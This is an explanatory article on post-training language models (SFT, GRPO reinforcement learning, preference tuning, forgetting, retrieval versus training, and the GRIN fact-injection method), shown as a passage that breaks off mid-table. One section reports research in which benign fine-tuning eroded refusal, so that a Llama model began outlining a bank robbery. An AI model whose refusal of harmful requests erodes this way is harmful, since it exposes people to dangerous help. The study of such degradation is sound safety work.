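# Updating a deployed language model by post-training: reinforcement learning, preference tuning and forgetting

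## How language models are trained after pre-training, and what forgetting means

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of adjustable numbers that are set by training. For each new piece of text, the network makes a prediction, a formula called the loss turns the error into a single number, and an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly to lower that number. The model learns facts through this process rather than from developers entering them one by one. Its knowledge of chief executives is stored in the same weights as its grammar, arithmetic and conversational style, so training that changes one can disturb the others.

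In pre-training, the first stage, a language model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it, using a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given a prompt asking for the capital of France, for example, it may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, as Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it turns the text predictor into an assistant. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training grew from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% by the end of 2026, while pre-training fell from 67% to 7%.

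A model's knowledge cutoff is the date where its training text ends. This date is not a sharp boundary. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes two dates, one for the end of the training data and one for the "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and dependable. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives June 2026 for both dates for that model, which came out on 1 September. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 has a reliable cutoff of February 2025, though Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of its training data. Such gaps probably arise because people keep writing about an event for years, so the last months before a cutoff are thinly covered.

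Using a language model after its release does not change its weights. If a user pastes a news article into a conversation, the model will draw on it there, but the next conversation starts without it. The model retains new knowledge across conversations only if it is trained again. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) describes today's models as largely "static" once deployed.

### One new fact, three ways to train on it

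In a hypothetical example, a freight company called Halden replaces its chief executive, Okafor, with her deputy, Lindqvist, a month after a model's training cutoff. When asked who runs Halden, the model names Okafor about three times in four. Otherwise it names Lindqvist, whose name often appeared near the company's in the training data. Someone now wants to train the model further so that it names Lindqvist.

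In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the trainer writes the answer out. The model sees the question together with the text "Lindqvist runs Halden", and the loss falls as the model gives that exact text a higher probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\beta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for a question from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, and $y$ for an answer to it. The answers come from a source $\pi_\beta$, which may be a human writer or another model. The model with its current weights gives the whole answer $y$ probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ after the question $x$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over questions and answers, and the logarithm is natural. The loss is called the negative log-likelihood of the given answers. Its minus sign makes it positive, and it shrinks towards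 zero as the probability rises towards one.

If the model gives "Lindqvist" a probability of 0.25, the loss on that name is 1.39. At 0.99 the loss is 0.01, and at one in a million it is 13.8, so training pushes the model hardest towards the answers it was least likely to give. Wolfe also stresses in *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs* that SFT heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to any answer in the data.

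SFT uses the same loss formula as pre-training, as Lambert points out, but the training differs in two practical ways. The trainer leaves the question's tokens out of the loss, so the model learns to produce answers rather than questions. The step size is also usually ten to a hundred times smaller. For the open model OLMo 2, it peaked at 0.0003 in pre-training and 0.00001 in SFT. Each step changes the weights to make "Lindqvist" more probable after this question and the alternatives less probable. The loss doesn't include any other question, so any change in the model's answers about other companies, or in its algebra, is a side effect.

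Reinforcement learning (RL) withholds the written answer. The model sees only the question, produces several answers of its own, and a checker scores each one, say 1 if it names Lindqvist and 0 if it does not. Training then makes the high-scoring answers more likely:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

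This is the policy-gradient loss. In RL, the "policy" is whatever chooses the next action, which here is the model. Most of the symbols mean the same as before, but the answers $y$ now come from the model itself, $\pi_\theta$, and each log-probability is weighted by the advantage $A(x,y)$, which measures how much better an answer scored than the model's other attempts at the same question. Training pushes an answer's probability up if its advantage is positive and down if it is negative, and an answer with zero advantage has no effect. SFT has no way to push an answer's probability down like this, because every answer it shows the model is one to imitate.

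Algorithms differ mainly in how they calculate the advantage. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which most of the experiments on forgetting use, takes each answer's score, subtracts the average score of all the answers drawn for the same question, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model answers the Halden question eight times and names Lindqvist twice. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight answers name Okafor, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO also clips its updates, so an answer stops contributing once its probability has moved a set fraction from its value when the model produced it.

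Preference tuning needs neither a written answer to copy nor a checker that knows the truth. A person, or another model acting as judge, reads two answers to the question and picks the better one. In the original form of the method, the trainer uses many such choices to build a reward model, a language model altered to output a single score $r$. The reward model treats the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_c$ to answer $y_r$ as a function of the difference between their scores:

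$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Reinforcement learning (RL) then trains the language model to produce responses with higher scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the language model on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

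Either way, training changes the weights so that answers like the preferred ones become more probable and answers like the rejected ones less probable. For Halden, this works only if the judge has heard the news. A judge who hasn't may well choose a well-written sentence about Okafor. Lambert describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify, so it is an odd way to correct a name.

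### On-policy data and KL divergence

Apart from the advantage, the two losses differ only in the source of $y$. Training is on-policy when the current model generates the answers, and off-policy otherwise. SFT on human-written text is off-policy. RL is on-policy in principle, but most RL runs are slightly off-policy because they take several steps on one batch of answers or sample from a copy of the model that is a few updates old.

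"On-policy" describes where the training data comes from, so SFT can be on-policy as well as RL. Shenfeld and colleagues test a method that samples answers from the current model, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest. This is SFT on the model's own correct answers, and it is on-policy as long as it samples new answers at each step. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) tests a variant, Self-SFT, that samples all its answers once, before training starts. Those answers match the model at the first step but become outdated as the weights change. Some writers on preference tuning would still call them on-policy because, as Lambert notes, that literature often uses the term for any answers from the same edition of the model.

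To say how far training has moved a model, researchers compare the probabilities it gives to answers before and after. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same possible answers it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{y}P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero when the two agree exactly and positive otherwise. It also depends on the order, as the Halden question shows. Let the original model, $\pi_0$, give Okafor 0.75 and Lindqvist 0.25, and let the updated model, $\pi$, give them 0.01 and 0.99. Then

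$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=0.75\ln\frac{0.75}{0.01}+0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.99}\approx 2.89$$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.75}+0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.25}\approx 1.32$$

The sum is weighted by the probabilities in whichever distribution comes first. With the original model first, the drop in the probability of "Okafor" has a weight of 0.75, because that is how often the original model gave that answer. With the updated model first, the weight is only 0.01, so the drop barely affects the sum. If further training lowers the probability of "Okafor" to 0.0001, the divergence rises to 6.35 with the original model first, but only to 1.39 with the updated model first. In practice there are too many possible answers to sum over, so implementations estimate the divergence from samples.

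Many RL set-ups subtract a penalty proportional to $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ from the reward to keep the model near its starting point, although Lambert reports that developers training models to reason now often switch it off. SFT and RL with this penalty can both be written as minimising a KL divergence between the model and a target distribution $\pi^*$. In SFT, $\pi^*$ is the distribution from which the example answers come, and the loss equals $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, called the forward KL, plus a constant. In RL with the penalty, $\pi^*$ is the starting model's distribution tilted towards high-scoring answers, and training minimises the reverse KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Chen and colleagues base their account of forgetting on this difference. Shenfeld and colleagues also write of forward and reverse KL, but they measure between the original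 model and the trained one rather than between a target and the trained one.

### What counts as forgetting

Forgetting is the loss of an ability or knowledge through further training. In the classic demonstration, in 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network the 17 sums that add one to a digit and then the 17 that add two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts that the network's accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of training on the new ones, and to 0% after 15 rounds.

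An update can change an old answer without causing forgetting. The Halden update is supposed to stop the model from naming Okafor as the current chief executive. If the model can also no longer state that she once ran the company, it has forgotten something. People use "forgetting" for several different events inside a model. A fact may be gone from the weights, a fact may remain there but the model fails to produce it when asked, or a habit may fade while the knowledge behind it remains.

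Early researchers suspected that a wrong answer did not prove a fact was gone. French describes a "savings" test, which measures how quickly a network relearns what it seems to have lost. Networks often relearned very fast, though later work found deeper losses. Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, ran a similar test on a language model. They trained it on one task and then another, and within 150 steps of the second, accuracy on the first fell from nearly 100% to around 10%. When they tried to recover the first task from those same weights, accuracy returned to nearly 100%, and it was still 96% at the end of training. They called this recoverable drop in accuracy "spurious forgetting."

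Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) show in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that a single training run can both erase knowledge and conceal it. They trained a small model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then only on biographies of new people. When the new answers overlapped with those of both old sets, recall of both declined slowly and steadily. When they overlapped only with B, recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly returned as it learned them, and then declined gradually without recovering. Set A never reappeared in training, so the facts the model could recall again must have remained in its weights.

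Their explanation is that, because all the new answers lie in one region of the vocabulary, early training pushes the internal representation of every fact, old and new, in a common direction towards that region. The representations of the old facts keep their positions relative to one another, but the model no longer produces the old answers. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the common push hinders it, and further training reverses the push. Meanwhile, the representation of each old fact also drifts a little in its own direction, and this drift builds up and causes the lasting damage. An update containing only new chief executives may partly resemble this case, since all its answers are names of people. It is less certain how far the pattern applies to large models. In the pre-trained language model that Palit and colleagues tested, old facts came back only when the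 subjects of the new facts gave no hint of the answers.

The clearest example of a weakened habit is refusal. Developers train assistants to decline harmful requests, and fine-tuning on ordinary data can make them do so less reliably. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu et al., 2026) gives the example of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that refused to explain how to rob a bank. After 200 steps of supervised fine-tuning on 1,600 harmless instructions, it began to lay out a plan. After the same amount of training on school arithmetic, the model still refused.

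Cao and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned models had lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. They fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, on eight original chat models and applied it unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. In 84 of these, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points, in one case to 91.7%. Yet at the last token of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before in every version. A few tokens later, just before the model begins its answer, the versions with weakened refusal kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the others. A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Even so, the result counts against the idea that these models had lost the distinction.

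A little training on old examples can restore a fact that the model still stores but no longer produces, but an erased fact has to be taught again. If the model still recognises harmful requests but no longer declines them, training needs to restore the link between recognising and declining.

### Gain and drop

Most experiments do not look inside the model. They compare test scores before and after training and report two numbers. New-task gain is the rise in accuracy on what the training was meant to teach. Prior-task drop is the average fall in accuracy on other abilities. Chen and colleagues, who call them target task gain and non-target tasks drop, define them in effect as

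$$\Delta_g=\mathcal{A}(\pi,\mathcal{T})-\mathcal{A}(\pi_0,\mathcal{T}),\qquad \Delta_d=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big[\mathcal{A}(\pi_0,\mathcal{T}'_j)-\mathcal{A}(\pi,\mathcal{T}'_j)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the share of correct answers, $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the model before and after, $\mathcal{T}$ is the new task, and $\mathcal{T}'_1$ to $\mathcal{T}'_M$ are the $M$ other tests. Suppose an update lifts accuracy on questions about new chief executives from 5% to 85%, while three other tests go from 70% to 66%, from 60% to 61% and from 80% to 62%. The gain is 80 points and the drop is 7.

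The average drop of 7 points includes a fall of 18 points on one test and leaves out any ability that the tests don't cover, so the choice of tests matters a good deal. Chen and colleagues train on one of three tasks (instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles), then test on the other two, competition mathematics and two sets of safety prompts. The average therefore combines lost knowledge with fewer refusals of unsafe requests, and doesn't show how much each contributes. It also doesn't show whether a fact the model fails to give has been erased or is still stored.

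A drop in performance on earlier tasks is also only informative alongside the gain on the new task, because a model that has barely changed will have forgotten little. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different settings for each method and compared the best retention each method reached at a given accuracy on the new task.

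## Choosing between retraining, retrieval and a post-training update

A developer can update an outdated language model in four main ways: pre-train a replacement, continue pre-training the existing model on recent text, supply current documents whenever the model answers a question, or post-train the model. These methods differ greatly in price and speed, and some are poor ways to teach a model facts.

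### What each option costs and how it fails

Pre-training a replacement renews the whole model at once. The developer gathers text up to a later date, can adopt a better architecture, and starts again from random weights. Pre-training used to account for most of the cost. For DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model of January 2025, Lambert lists 2.66 million GPU-hours of pre-training and 0.14 million of RL. Reflection AI pre-trained its Beam model, released in October 2026, in under four weeks on 6,144 GPUs, then ran RL on about 10,500 GPUs for another four weeks. Pre-training therefore took at most 4.1 million GPU-hours and RL about 7.1 million. GPU-hours overstate RL's share of the computation, because an RL run spends much of its time generating answers. Even so, a large part of the cost of replacing a model now goes to RL, which teaches the new model the skills of the old one.

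A replacement model is also out of date on the day it is released. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Axios, 2026), but its knowledge cutoff was 30 April, four months earlier (*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI documentation).

Continued pre-training starts from a saved copy of the old model and resumes the original training on new text, such as recent news or a firm's own documents. The compute required depends mainly on the amount of new text, so a modest collection needs little. Trainers usually take smaller steps than in the original run to limit forgetting. A common failure is that the model absorbs the text but cannot use it. Hou, An and colleagues (2026), in *From Memorization to Absorption*, note that models trained on raw documents often cannot produce the facts when asked directly.

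Retrieval changes the prompt and leaves the weights alone. Usually, an embedding model turns each passage in a library into a list of numbers and does the same with the user's question. The software then pastes the passages whose numbers best match the question's into the prompt. Web search uses a search engine instead of the library. A new document takes effect as soon as someone adds it, and deleting it withdraws the fact. Each question requires time to search and gives the model more text to read. Retrieval fails when the search returns the wrong passages, when the answer is scattered over several pages, or when the model never searches. Hou and colleagues point out that a model with partial knowledge may be confident enough to answer wrongly without looking anything up. A model that confidently names Okafor as Halden's chief executive is at risk of this.

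A developer can add a single important fact to the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation, instead of having the model search for it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) published an example from the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two other Claude models because of US export controls, then restored it on 1 July. Anthropic says Opus 5's knowledge ends in May, so it added a paragraph with the dates of both events, explained that Claude "knows about them only from this notice", and told it to check for newer information when it can search. Such a paragraph takes minutes to write and needs no training, but it takes up room in every conversation.

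Of the three options, post-training varies the most in cost. Hou and colleagues updated a 4-billion-parameter model on two GPUs, while Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, warns that complete post-training at the frontier is becoming too expensive for groups without large funding, much as pre-training had by early 2023. Post-training can also have side effects on abilities that the training data does not cover. When it is used to teach facts, the model may recall them only when a question resembles the training examples.

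Direct editing is a more targeted technique. An algorithm finds the weights that most affect one stored association, such as the link between Halden and Okafor, and calculates a small change that redirects it. Edits are quick, but the model often fails to infer what follows from the new fact, and damage tends to build up over many edits. Direct editing is still mainly a research method.

### Retrieval compared with training

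*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023), an early direct comparison, favoured retrieval by a wide margin. It tested three 7-billion-parameter models on 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training data ended. The researchers either let the models retrieve passages from Wikipedia or continued pre-training them on the same material. One version of the training added ten GPT-4 paraphrases of each passage. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

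| Model | No update | Retrieval | Training | Training with paraphrases | Training with paraphrases, plus retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 87.5 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3 | 58.5 | 21.9 | 39.2 | 52.0 |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6 | 87.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 82.6 |

Training on the plain articles helped two of the models slightly and made the third much worse. Training on paraphrases helped all three, probably because a model trained on many wordings of a fact depends less on any one of them. Combining training with retrieval gave lower scores than retrieval alone in every case, so the training seems to have made the models a little worse at using retrieved passages.

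The test favoured retrieval because GPT-4 wrote the questions from the same passages that the search could find, so a matching passage always existed. Ovadia and colleagues trained the models only by continued pre-training. They left out supervised fine-tuning and RL because they thought both improved a model's behaviour and the quality of its answers but had little effect on how much it knows.

By 2026, at least one experiment had found a much smaller gap between training and retrieval. Hou and colleagues trained a small model by combining RL with supplied correct answers. It then answered 35.1% of questions about new facts correctly, compared with 40.0% with retrieval. On documents that contradicted what the model had already learned, training did better than retrieval, by 43.7% to 38.6%. The comparison may favor training because such a small model makes poor use of retrieved text, but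 it does show that a small firm running a small model can no longer assume that retrieval will work better.

Training and retrieval also work better together when the training teaches the model to search. In *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), Engram, a company that works on memory for AI agents, gave models a large collection of files and a set of notes about them, then trained the models with GRPO on tasks that required both. One collection was the archive of an imaginary law firm, with about 100 million tokens. The reward combined accuracy with a penalty for cost, and the notes stayed fixed during training. Accuracy on new tasks rose by 7 to 20 percentage points across three collections, and the training cost between 5% and 30% as much as writing the notes.

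Engram then made edits to the notes amounting to 23 million tokens. A model trained on the first version still did better than an untrained one. If the training had mainly put the notes' contents into the weights, the edits should have removed much of the benefit. Engram concludes that the models learned general strategies, such as when to distrust a note and open the original file. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the design of the test supports it. In this case, RL made a model better at finding current facts, which stayed in files that anyone could edit.

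### What the laboratories do between major models

Knowledge cutoffs and release dates give some idea of how large developers update their models. The European Union's AI Act also requires them to publish summaries of their training data, and the form for these summaries has a field for whether the model is a modification of an earlier one.

| Model | Released | Knowledge cutoff | Stated relation to earlier models |
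|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | January 2025 | Not a modification or fine-tune |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | January 2025 | Based on Gemini 3 Pro |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | March 2026 | Based on Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | March 2026; January 2025 in some domains | Based on Gemini 3.6 Flash |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | April 2026 | Not a modification or fine-tune |
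| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | January 2026 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | June 2026 | – |

Google gives the most detail. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes every later member of the Gemini 3 Pro family as "based on" that model, and adds that Google may periodically update models after the January 2025 cutoff. The summary does not define "based on", but the family includes small, cheap models as well as large ones, so the phrase probably does not always mean further training of the same weights.

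Gemini 3.5 Flash came out on 19 May 2026 with a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, 16 months earlier, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* page. Two months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* model card (2026) gave a cutoff of March 2026. The card for the next release, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), states that users can expect updated information in some domains, but that the model's knowledge in others may still end in January 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* card has the same warning.

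A new pre-training run on the whole web up to March 2026 would be unlikely to leave gaps like that. Google more likely trained an older base model on a selection of recent material, which would make these models the best public evidence that a large laboratory adds facts between pre-training runs. Google does not name the method, but either continued pre-training or supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers about recent events would fit the description.

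By contrast, OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model" in *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It makes the same statement about two earlier models in *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026). Taken at face value, this means that OpenAI trained all three models from scratch. Each summary also covers "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so OpenAI may revise a model after launch without publishing a new summary.

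Anthropic's cutoffs are harder to interpret. A shared date is weak evidence of a common base, so the January 2026 cutoff listed for Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 does not establish that they have one. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for four then-current models, from the small, fast Haiku 5.5 to the slower and far more expensive Fable 5.1, and these are very unlikely to share weights. Fable 5.2, which has since replaced Fable 5.1, also has a June cutoff. The cutoff moved forward by five months between Fable 5, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page dates to 9 June, and Fable 5.1 twelve weeks later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls Fable 5.1 a new model, but its account of the training does not mention whether the two share a base.

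The documents are much clearer about skills and behaviour. Google DeepMind presents Gemini 3.6 Flash as better at coding and office work and as using fewer tokens. It says Gemini 3.7 Flash brought algorithmic improvements to reasoning, and the model's score on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, rose from 48.6% to 65.3%. Google lists instruction-tuning, RL and human-preference data among the post-training material for the family. Anthropic says the post-training of Fable 5.1 aimed to make the model an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Anthropic's published constitution.

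Lambert reproduces a Microsoft AI chart that breaks down a day of RL by type of problem. The categories include mathematics, tool use, competitive coding, web development and software engineering. A typical software engineering attempt lasts 93 minutes. The category closest to current knowledge is web research, which has a median of 89 turns per attempt and trains a model to look things up.

No laboratory reports using RL to add facts in these documents. They describe post-training as a way to change skills and behaviour. Google also reports newer facts, but doesn't explain how it added them.

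### Whether "stopgap" is the right word

Post-training updates can be considered interim because large developers will build new models anyway. Hou and colleagues make this argument about their own RL method for teaching facts. The compute needed to sample answers for RL grows with the size of the model and the number of facts. In their runs, the model produced eight answers per question on each of three passes through the data. For a trillion-parameter model and an update covering the whole world's news, they write, sampling may take nearly as much compute as full retraining. Retraining is then the better choice, because it can also bring a new architecture. They recommend their method where retraining the base "is not an option", for example when a company wants to add internal knowledge to a model or has to get new facts into use quickly.

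A firm that customises someone else's model usually has no access to the original training data and could not afford to use it. It can often pay for further training instead. Google, for instance, began offering customers a preview of RL fine-tuning for Gemini models through its cloud console in September 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The customer supplies the reward, either as a short program or as another model acting as judge.

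A post-training update may be lost when the provider retires the model. The model card for Gemini 3.7 Flash is dated 13 August 2026 in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* list. On 8 October, Google retired the model and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Weight changes made for one model do not carry over to another, so a firm that tunes a model available for only two months should expect to repeat the tuning on its replacement.

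The opposing view is that developers should normally keep a model current by updating its weights. In their introduction, Hou and colleagues criticize periodic retraining for treating new knowledge as a by-product when it should be a "first class objective". They expect their method to become more attractive at large scale once architectures stop improving and developers retrain mainly to refresh what a model knows. Shenfeld and colleagues also want models that keep learning for as long as they are in use.

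The rising cost of RL is a good argument for updating an existing model instead of training a new one. If post-training is most of the work in making a new model, then discarding a model because its facts are out of date also discards the expensive part. Developers can recover some of the skills learned in post-training by distilling them from old models into a new one, but they still have to pay for the distillation.

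There are currently two reasons not to update a model by post-training. The first is that pre-training can be fast. Lambert reports that the laboratory Thinking Machines pre-trained its 594-billion-parameter Inkling 2 Small in under three days, then spent nine days on RL. A developer who can pre-train a new base model that quickly has less reason to update the old one. The second is that continual updating requires many successive rounds of training, and Hou and colleagues tested only one. They leave open whether knowledge would accumulate over repeated rounds or whether each round would damage what the model learned in the previous one.

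For facts, "stopgap" seems right for now. Facts added by post-training are needed only until the next base model arrives with later data, and the Gemini cards suggest that the added knowledge may have gaps in the meantime. The word is misleading for skills and behaviour, because every new base model needs post-training, which makes it a permanent part of making a model. A developer that moves to a new base loses the weight changes but can reuse the example answers, graders and practice tasks.

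### Which method suits which change

If a small set of facts changes often, it belongs in the prompt or behind a search tool. If Halden has just replaced its chief executive, it may do so again, and correcting a line of text is easier than a second round of training. The prompt should also include an instruction to check the supplied text or search results, because the model may otherwise give the outdated answer stored in its weights.

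Retrieval is the sensible starting point for a body of internal documents, because documents change and a search system can hide a salary file from people who aren't authorized to see it. A model trained on that file can't reliably withhold its contents. If the model searches badly or misreads what it finds, RL on realistic search tasks is worth trying before training it on the documents' contents. Training on the contents makes most sense when the model has to work without access to the documents, or when typical questions combine facts from many documents and retrieval keeps missing some of them.

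The case for post-training is strongest when the model needs a new skill, because adding documents to the prompt won't make a model that programs poorly into a good programmer. RL fits when software can check the result and the model already succeeds some of the time. If every attempt fails, GRPO has no successes to reinforce, and the trainer needs to start with supervised fine-tuning on worked examples or use a stronger base model.

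To correct a behaviour such as long-winded answers or needless refusals, a developer should first try an instruction in the system prompt, which takes almost no effort and is easy to remove. If the instruction doesn't work, or works only in short conversations, the developer has to change the model's weights. Supervised fine-tuning works when someone can write out the right answers. Preference tuning is better when people can recognise a good answer but would struggle to write one or state the rule.

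## Teaching a model facts it has never seen

In the Halden example, the model already named Lindqvist a quarter of the time, so RL had correct answers to reinforce. Suppose instead that Halden had hired an outsider, Marchetti, whose name the model had never seen alongside the company's. The model would almost never produce her name on its own, so the training would have to supply it.

### Why on-policy RL stalls on an unknown fact

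If GRPO samples eight answers to "Who runs Halden?" and none names Marchetti, the correct answer, all eight score 0. Every advantage is then 0, so the reward has no effect on the weights. A score of 0 marks an answer as wrong without identifying the right one.

A small chance of success doesn't help much. If each answer has a probability of 0.001 of being right, the probability that a group of eight contains at least one right answer is

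$$1-(1-0.001)^8\approx 0.008$$

or 0.8%. The trainer would have to draw about 125 groups, a thousand answers in all, for each useful group. A lone success among eight has an advantage of 2.65, so the model would learn a good deal from it. But 0.001 is optimistic for a name of several tokens that the model has never linked to the company. At one in a million, the expected wait is 125,000 groups.

The same barrier exists in reasoning tasks. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), the baseline methods never scored above zero on problems that the model always failed. Adding easier problems, which the model sometimes solved, worked because the steps it learned on them carried over to the hard ones. This is unlikely to work for isolated facts, because practice at naming the heads of other freight companies doesn't help a model guess Marchetti.

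### Inserting the correct answer into the group

Hou and colleagues avoid the problem by adding the correct answer to each group. Their method, Golden-GRPO Injection (GRIN), has three stages and does not need a stronger model as a teacher.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Software splits each new document into sentences, and the model being updated writes short question-and-answer pairs from each sentence. The trainer then fine-tunes the model for five passes over these pairs. After this stage, the model can often answer questions worded like the ones it trained on, but it does poorly on other wordings and on questions that combine facts.

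In the next stage, the model writes a broader set of questions. It receives a whole document followed by the marker that opens a user's turn, and continues with a question a user might ask. It then writes an answer with the document still in its context, first recalling the relevant facts and then stating the conclusion. Because the prompt contains the whole document, a question can draw on several sentences. Some of these questions are poor, but Hou and colleagues accept this for the sake of wider coverage.

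The last stage is RL, with the documents removed. For each question the model produces eight answers, and the trainer adds the stored "golden" answer as a ninth. Suppose for simplicity that the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and that all eight of the model's attempts fail. The average reward of the nine answers is 1/9. The advantage of the golden answer, $A^\star$, and that of each failure, $A_i$, are then

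$$A^\star = 1-\tfrac{1}{9}\approx 0.89,\qquad A_i = 0-\tfrac{1}{9}\approx -0.11$$

Training now raises the probability of the golden answer and slightly lowers the probability of the wrong ones. If the model gets $k$ of its eight answers right, the golden answer's advantage is $(8-k)/9$. This advantage is 0.44 when half the answers are right and zero when all eight are, so training on a fact stops once the model has reliably learned it.

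These advantages leave out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Hou and colleagues drop it to keep the golden answer's advantage large early in training, but that reasoning is doubtful for this example because dividing would raise the advantage from 0.89 to 2.83. Their actual reward is also graded rather than 0 or 1. It gives 0.5 for the right format, up to 0.5 for overlap with the golden answer's wording and 1 for containing the key word, and it subtracts 0.25 for giving more than one final answer.

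### Why importance weighting cancels the lesson

The golden answer is off-policy, because the model produced it while reading the document and would not produce it from memory. The standard correction for off-policy data is importance weighting, which multiplies an answer's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the source. With that weight, the golden answer pushes the weights $\theta$ in the direction

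$$A^\star\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y^\star\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{source}}(y^\star\mid x)}\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^\star\mid x)$$

where $y^\star$ is the golden answer and $\nabla_\theta$ marks the direction in weight space that raises the quantity after it fastest. Suppose the source gives "Marchetti" a probability of 0.9 and the current model gives it 0.001. The ratio is about 0.0011, which shrinks an advantage of 0.89 to roughly 0.001. The eight wrong answers come from the current model, so their ratios stay near 1 and their advantages of −0.11 keep almost their full force. The model would learn to stop giving its old answers without learning the new one.

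Hou and colleagues remove the ratio for the golden answer and keep it for the others. The golden answer's gradient term is then $A^\star\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^\star\mid x)$, which is the SFT gradient multiplied by the advantage. So even in this method, the model learns the new fact by imitating a written answer. RL determines how strongly the model imitates that answer, penalises its wrong answers and reinforces correct answers in its own words.

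### How well it works

The tests use two sets of documents. BLANK contains 776 wiki texts about facts that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, had not learned, including pages written after its training data ended. COUNTER contains 252 texts that contradict what the model had learned. Hou and colleagues made these by having Qwen3-4B write encyclopedia articles from memory and having a larger model replace the names, dates and figures with invented ones. In one article, Apple's shares trade in New York under the symbol APL instead of AAPL.

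Each set has questions about a single fact, questions that ask for two to four facts from different places, and questions that require an inference, such as someone's age when they took a job. For COUNTER, Hou and colleagues also sampled five answers to each single-fact question and counted how often at least one contained the old belief. All figures below are percentages.

| Method | BLANK, single fact | BLANK, several facts | BLANK, inference | BLANK, average | COUNTER, average | Old belief resurfaces |
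|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 11.43 | 1.02 | 0.55 | 4.33 | 2.33 | 89.92 |
| Retrieval | 69.50 | 11.26 | 39.34 | 40.03 | 38.60 | 8.93 |
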